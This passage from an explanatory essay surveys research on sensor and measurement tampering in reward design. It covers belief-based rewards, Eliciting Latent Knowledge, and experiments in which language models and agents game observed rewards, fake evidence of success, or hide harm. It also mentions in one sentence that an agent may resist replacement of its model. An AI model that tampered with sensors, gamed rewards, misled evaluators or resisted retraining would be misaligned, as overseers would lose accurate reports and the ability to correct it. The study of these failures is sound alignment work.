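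Greater accuracy reduces the problem without removing it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the real world. The paper proves that this is true of essentially every imperfect model when the agent can choose among all stationary policies (rules that depend only on the current state), and even when it can choose only among nearly optimal ones. It also gives a planning horizon within which any such reversal stays small:

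H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

Here δ is the model's largest error in the probabilities of the next state, and rewards run from 0 to 1. If the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most H, the model's estimate of each of the two policies' values is off by at most ε. For ε = 1, δ = 0.01 allows a horizon of 11 steps, and a horizon of 101 steps requires δ = 0.0001. The proofs cover finite worlds that the agent observes fully, so they don't directly apply to an agent with a corruptible camera. They also show only that a misranked pair of policies exists, not that training will find it.

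The usual fix is to retrain the model on the policy's own failures. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, one round of this raised success on hard tasks from 83.4% to 88.6%, and two rounds with a different world model raised it from 66.6% to 84.8%. Jiang and colleagues also retrained their model on new data from the improved policy. They started some imagined runs close to the points where the policy had been failing, which left less time for errors to build up, and average success reached 69.5%. For an agent with belief-based rewards, each round of retraining replaces the predictive model. A TI-considering agent may resist this replacement. Whether or not the agent is TI-considering, its reward function must be able to read the new model's belief states.

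## Getting the reward function to read the right beliefs

A belief-based reward solves input tampering only if the reward function can determine from the agent's belief state whether the task is complete. Everitt and Hutter attach this condition to Claim 9 in the 2021 version. If the reward function misreads some belief states, the agent can earn reward by getting into those states, even if its camera and model work properly.

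The belief state has to contain the relevant information, the reward function has to read the part that concerns the task, and the designer needs trustworthy examples from which to learn that reading. Everitt and Hutter find it somewhat reassuring that the agent has no reason to tamper with its predictive model. Without such tampering, a given belief state keeps its meaning, so people can at least in principle work out what it means, although ordinary retraining can still change that meaning.

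### The history has to reveal whether the task is done

A belief state summarises the agent's past actions and observations, so it cannot contain more information than they do. Before building anything, a designer can therefore check whether the task could succeed in one case and fail in another while the agent's actions and observations are exactly the same in both. If so, any reward function based on that history or on the belief state will give both cases the same reward.

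The self-driving car passes this check despite its faulty GPS receiver. The latest reading is the same whether the car drove to the destination or used the bug. But the record also includes the car's actions, and a car that stayed at home has no record of driving. A reward function that uses the whole record could therefore give that car no reward. Everitt and Hutter call this a history-based reward.

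Their Claim 7 is that if some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, then some history-based reward function avoids input tampering. A deterministic policy always picks the same action after the same record, so the reward function can compare each action in the record with the one the policy would have picked, and give reward only while they all match. In the gridworld, it would reward an agent that takes one step up, one step right and then stops. An agent that goes to collect fake diamonds departs from the policy and gets no further reward, whatever its camera shows.

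This reward function is of little practical use, because a designer who could write it could install the policy directly. It would also give no reward for a quicker route the designer had not thought of. A useful reward function must reward success however the agent achieves it, and Claim 7 does not show how to find one. Everitt and Hutter point out that a history-based reward can capture any task that a belief-based reward can. The belief state is more convenient because it is shorter than the full history and contains everything the agent uses to plan.

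A model trained to predict observations can also leave out information that doesn't help it predict them. Suppose a robot has to disinfect a table and has only a camera. The table looks the same with or without bacteria, so once the disinfectant has dried, the model can predict every later image without keeping track of whether the robot applied any. Giving the robot a swab that changes colour when it touches bacteria would fix this, because some future observations would then depend on whether bacteria are present. The same applies in the gridworld, where a fifth fake clears the agent's view. The real positions of the diamonds therefore affect what the agent might see later, so tracking them helps the model predict observations even while fakes cover the camera.

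Engineers can check a trained model by training a classifier on cases with known outcomes to predict the outcome from the model's belief state. If the classifier is accurate on new cases, the belief state contains the information needed. If it fails, the information may be missing, or the classifier may be too simple to extract it. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar check on a language model that predicts what short programs will print. When trained on the true answers, the model easily learned to tell whether a program had left a diamond in a simulated vault.

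### Finding the right concept in the model

The designer writes the reward function before the agent has learned its model, so the designer cannot refer to the model's variables directly. Hibbard proposed writing specifications that an algorithm would later match to structures in the learned model. For example, a reward for John Smith's health might identify him by his name, his address and some photographs. In Hibbard's world of three variables, the specification was "the variable that the agent does not observe", which matched r.

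The specification would have matched nothing if that world had contained no hidden variable, and the match would have been ambiguous if it had contained two. When there is no clear match, Hibbard's agent either fails or keeps learning, since a later model may contain one. The match can also change as the model improves. Hibbard assumes that a matching algorithm exists but does not supply one.

He accepts that this approach cannot work if the designer knows nothing about the environment, but he argues that ordinary rewards have the same weakness. A designer who trusts an observed reward signal already makes the substantial assumption that it accurately reflects what the agent should do. This is a fair reply, but it only shows that both approaches need prior knowledge, not that the knowledge is equally easy to get.

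In the 2019 preprint, Everitt and Hutter point out that the gridworld agent's model may not clearly distinguish real diamonds from fake ones stuck to the camera lens, since the agent has to represent both to predict what the camera will show. A reward function might then respond to "a diamond appears in the goal area" instead of "a diamond is in the goal area". It would give 4 points a step for four fakes, as the camera-based reward did, even though it reads only the agent's model. Engineers can check for this mistake by testing cases where only one of these statements is true, such as a fake diamond over an empty tile or a real diamond behind a fake rock.

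Even a correct match may not survive a change in the model's ontology, the set of states and objects the agent uses to model the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) explains that a goal the designer defined in one ontology may have no clear meaning in the next. For example, an agent might aim to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model that contains no atoms as distinct objects, its goal is no longer defined. Rewards based on observations avoid this problem because the set of possible observations stays the same however the model changes. De Blanc still rejects them because the agent may manipulate the signal.

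His solution is to translate new states into old ones. A map φ gives, for each new state s′, a probability for each old state s, and the new state's value is the average of the old values:

U_new(s′) = Σ_s φ(s | s′) × U_old(s).

To choose φ, he pairs it with a second map in the opposite direction and checks how well each model can substitute for the other. If we translate a state from the new model into the old one, predict the result of an action there, and translate that result back, it should be as close as possible to the new model's prediction. The two models should also predict the same observations.

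De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five locations. In the best of ten runs, φ matched each new end with the corresponding old end, so only the right-hand end kept a value of 1. It split the new middle location almost equally between the two old inner ones, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. If the goal had been the third of the four old locations, the same map would have given a value of 1 to the fourth new location and 0.496 to the middle one, and it is hard to say whether a designer would have wanted that.

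The method should also handle the agent whose new model stores a 90% belief as (0.1, 0.9) instead of (0.9, 0.1). De Blanc requires the map to ignore how each model labels its states, so the map would swap the two numbers back if clean and dirty rooms look different or respond differently to actions. He describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also starts from an ontology that the designer understood well enough to assign values by hand, which a neural network may never have had.

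### Translating the model or imitating the viewer

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) asks how to train a system to report facts that its model already represents. In its example, an AI controls a vault that protects a diamond. A predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and outputs the video that the vault's camera would record. If the actions include putting a picture in front of the camera, the predictor has to take the picture into account to get the video right. Its internal state must therefore contain the fact that the camera is blocked, although the video doesn't show it.

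"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" considers adding a "reporter", a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People would train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well on these cases. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's representation of the diamond into an answer in human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the predicted video, and gives that as its answer.

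A belief-based reward function is a reporter that answers only whether the task is done. Suppose the cleaning robot's designer does not understand the robot's actions well enough to notice that one of them tapes the camera. The plan to tape the camera scores 0.1 with a direct translator, as under Algorithm 9, but 1.0 with a human simulator, as under Algorithm 8, so the human simulator restores the incentive to tamper.

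Errors in the training answers make this worse. If the picture in front of the camera fools people in two of 100 training cases, a perfect human simulator matches all 100 of their answers and a perfect direct translator matches only 98, so training would favour the simulator.

Christiano and colleagues argue that the method can fail, not that it usually would. They look for training methods that work in the worst case, so they reject a method if they find one plausible way it could fail. They also think it plausible that a reporter would learn to translate directly, since the predictor has already inferred what is happening. A designer with a particular robot may be satisfied with evidence that its reporter learned to do so.

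A direct translator also works only if the AI's model contains counterparts to the things people care about. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that people's values depend on variables in their own models of the world, and that these variables may have no counterpart in another model. For example, someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts wants ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. If an AI has an accurate model with no ghosts in it, nothing in that model corresponds to what the person values. If the AI adopts the person's model instead, it may make bad predictions.

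Wentworth accepts that many concepts do carry over. A very different mind could learn to recognise trees, for instance, because they recur all over the Earth and knowing about one helps to predict others. Diamonds and clean rooms are probably more like trees than ghosts, so the problem seems less serious for a robot with a physical task than for an AI that has to satisfy human values in general. A reward function could also give no reward when it finds no match, which would make the agent useless but would not lead it to pursue the wrong thing.

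Another reply is that an agent that has learned English already has some concept of what people mean by "diamond", so the designer can find that concept by asking the agent. Language models have made this easier to believe than it was in 2020. But the designer still has to connect the reward to that concept, and the agent's answers might come from a human simulator.

### Where the training signal comes from

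The designer could avoid these questions by letting the agent learn the reward function from experience. Agents in the Dreamer family, which practise inside a learned model of their environment, have a component that predicts reward from the model's internal state. Engineers train this component on the rewards the agent has received. It does not remove the incentive to tamper, even though it resembles a model-based reward in taking a modelled state as its input.

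Suppose the cleaning robot gets its observed rewards from a camera-based program and sometimes tapes the camera during training. Each time it does, it receives a reward of 1, whether or not the room is clean. A predictor that fits this data well will output 1 for any state in which the camera is taped, so the robot will score taping at 1.0 and cleaning at 0.7. If the robot never tapes the camera during training, the predictor has to extrapolate from other states. Its prediction for taped states might be correct, but further training would make it wrong once the robot taped the camera. Engineers can test whether the predictor rewards tampering by corrupting the sensor themselves and comparing the predicted reward with the outcome they know to be true.

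Everitt and Hutter suggest in the preprint that people could supply the training signal instead. In online reward modelling, people keep giving feedback on the agent's behaviour, and a reward model learns from it. Here, the reward model would assign rewards to the agent's internal states and adapt to changes in the agent's representation. This works only if the people know what happened. If they watch through the taped camera, they will approve of the dirty room, and the reward model will learn to reward internal states that represent a taped camera.

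People do make such mistakes. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses a simulated robot hand that was meant to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes rewarded the hand because they thought it had grasped the ball, when it was only in front of the ball. The paper proposes modelling what the evaluators believe, so that their feedback can be interpreted as a judgement of the behaviour they thought they saw.

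In a simplified version of their mathematics, let g be the value of grasping the ball and h the value of holding the hand in front of it. An evaluator sees the hand in front of the ball, believes that it has grasped the ball and gives a score of 1. Ordinary training would set h = 1. Training with a correct model of the evaluator's belief would instead set g = 1 and leave h unknown. Finding h requires the evaluator to see that the hand is only in front of the ball, for instance from another camera angle. If the evaluator then gives a score of 0, h = 0. Lang and Forré prove that feedback determines all the values if the evaluators' beliefs, across everything they might observe, linearly span the combinations of features that can occur.

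The proposal is theoretical, and it needs a model of when people are fooled, which may be as hard to get as a direct translator. More cameras would help the evaluators, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on them, because a sufficiently capable planner might find a way to fool every camera.

### Experiments on sensor tampering

A direct test of model-based rewards would be to train an agent on a reward computed from its learned belief state, give it a way to corrupt its sensors, and see whether the agent corrupts them. None of the three experiments below does this, but each tests part of the problem.

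When Çağatan and Zhao ran the Tomato Watering task, GPT-4.1-mini also had a gap between its observed and hidden scores. It averaged 10.72 on observed reward and 3.64 on the hidden score, a gap of about 7 points, compared with about 10 for GPT-5-mini. None of the four models tested scored above 5.01 on the hidden measure, out of a possible 15 or so. Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models by reinforcement learning, but on four other environments, none of which involves corrupting a sensor. One was a boat race that the agent can game by going back and forth over one tile. There, the observed reward of the two largest models rose to about 22 while their hidden score ended near 0. These training results are relevant to the problem, but they don't test the proposed solution, because the training used the environment's observed reward throughout.

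Roger and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to recognise tampering without seeing examples labelled as tampering. In one of their four datasets, short Python programs put a diamond in a vault, and two parties then run code that may remove it or interfere with the checks. Three measurements follow: how shiny the shiniest object is, how hard the hardest object is, and whether the printed description of the vault contains "Diamond". In one faked success, a thief takes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, after other code has already altered the other two measurements.

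The training data include 5,000 simple programs on which the measurements are always right and 20,000 harder ones on which they may be wrong. All three measurements are positive on half of the harder programs, 40% because the diamond is there and 10% because of tampering. If a reward were given whenever all three were positive, one in five rewards on these programs would therefore be for tampering. The task is to turn a model that predicts the measurements into one that detects the diamond, without being told whether the diamond is there in any of the harder programs. Simple fine-tuning may fail because the model can learn to predict whether all the measurements will be positive, which gives the right answer on every simple program.

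The score is the probability that the model ranks a random real success above a random fake one. The best techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the maximum. A model trained on the true answers solved the diamond task easily, so the information is present and the difficulty is in learning to read it. The programs and their tampering came from hand-written templates, so the experiment cannot show what an agent would do if its reward depended on the reading.

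*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. In a small simulated world, an agent can bring water to people who ask for it or earn reward by working on its own task. Failing to meet a request within two steps counts as harm. The agent also learns to score how acceptable each action is, and a veto blocks actions that score below 0.5 whenever a better one is available. After training, Balogh gave the agent a new action, "hide", which earns a high reward, helps nobody and falsifies the evidence of harm.

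One version of the agent learned its measure from reports of harm, and another from changes in the state of the person who needed water. When hiding made every report read "fine", the first version gave hiding a perfect score of 1.00 and hid on almost every step. Its reported harm was 0.000 per step, but its real harm was 0.264, about 22 times the unavoidable level of 0.012. The second version scored hiding at 0.20 whenever it would cause a missed deadline, and its harm stayed at the unavoidable level. Introducing hiding at the start of training instead of afterwards made no difference.

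In another variant, hiding removed the waiting person from the agent's view, so nobody observed the missed deadline. The state-based version still avoided the harm, because Balogh's rules count a request that disappears without the person receiving water as a missed deadline. This is a small example of a reward designer using the history, because the agent had seen the request and never saw anyone meet it.

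The comparison supports basing judgements on states, but Balogh supplied much of what a real agent would have to learn. The world came with a definition of harm and a model of every ordinary action, and the state-based measure was a table computed from these rather than a reading of a neural network's beliefs. The measure also worked as a veto, while the agent's reward still came from its own task. Balogh adds that the state-based measure would fail if the agent could fake the delivery of the water, leaving only the thanks of the person who drank it as evidence.
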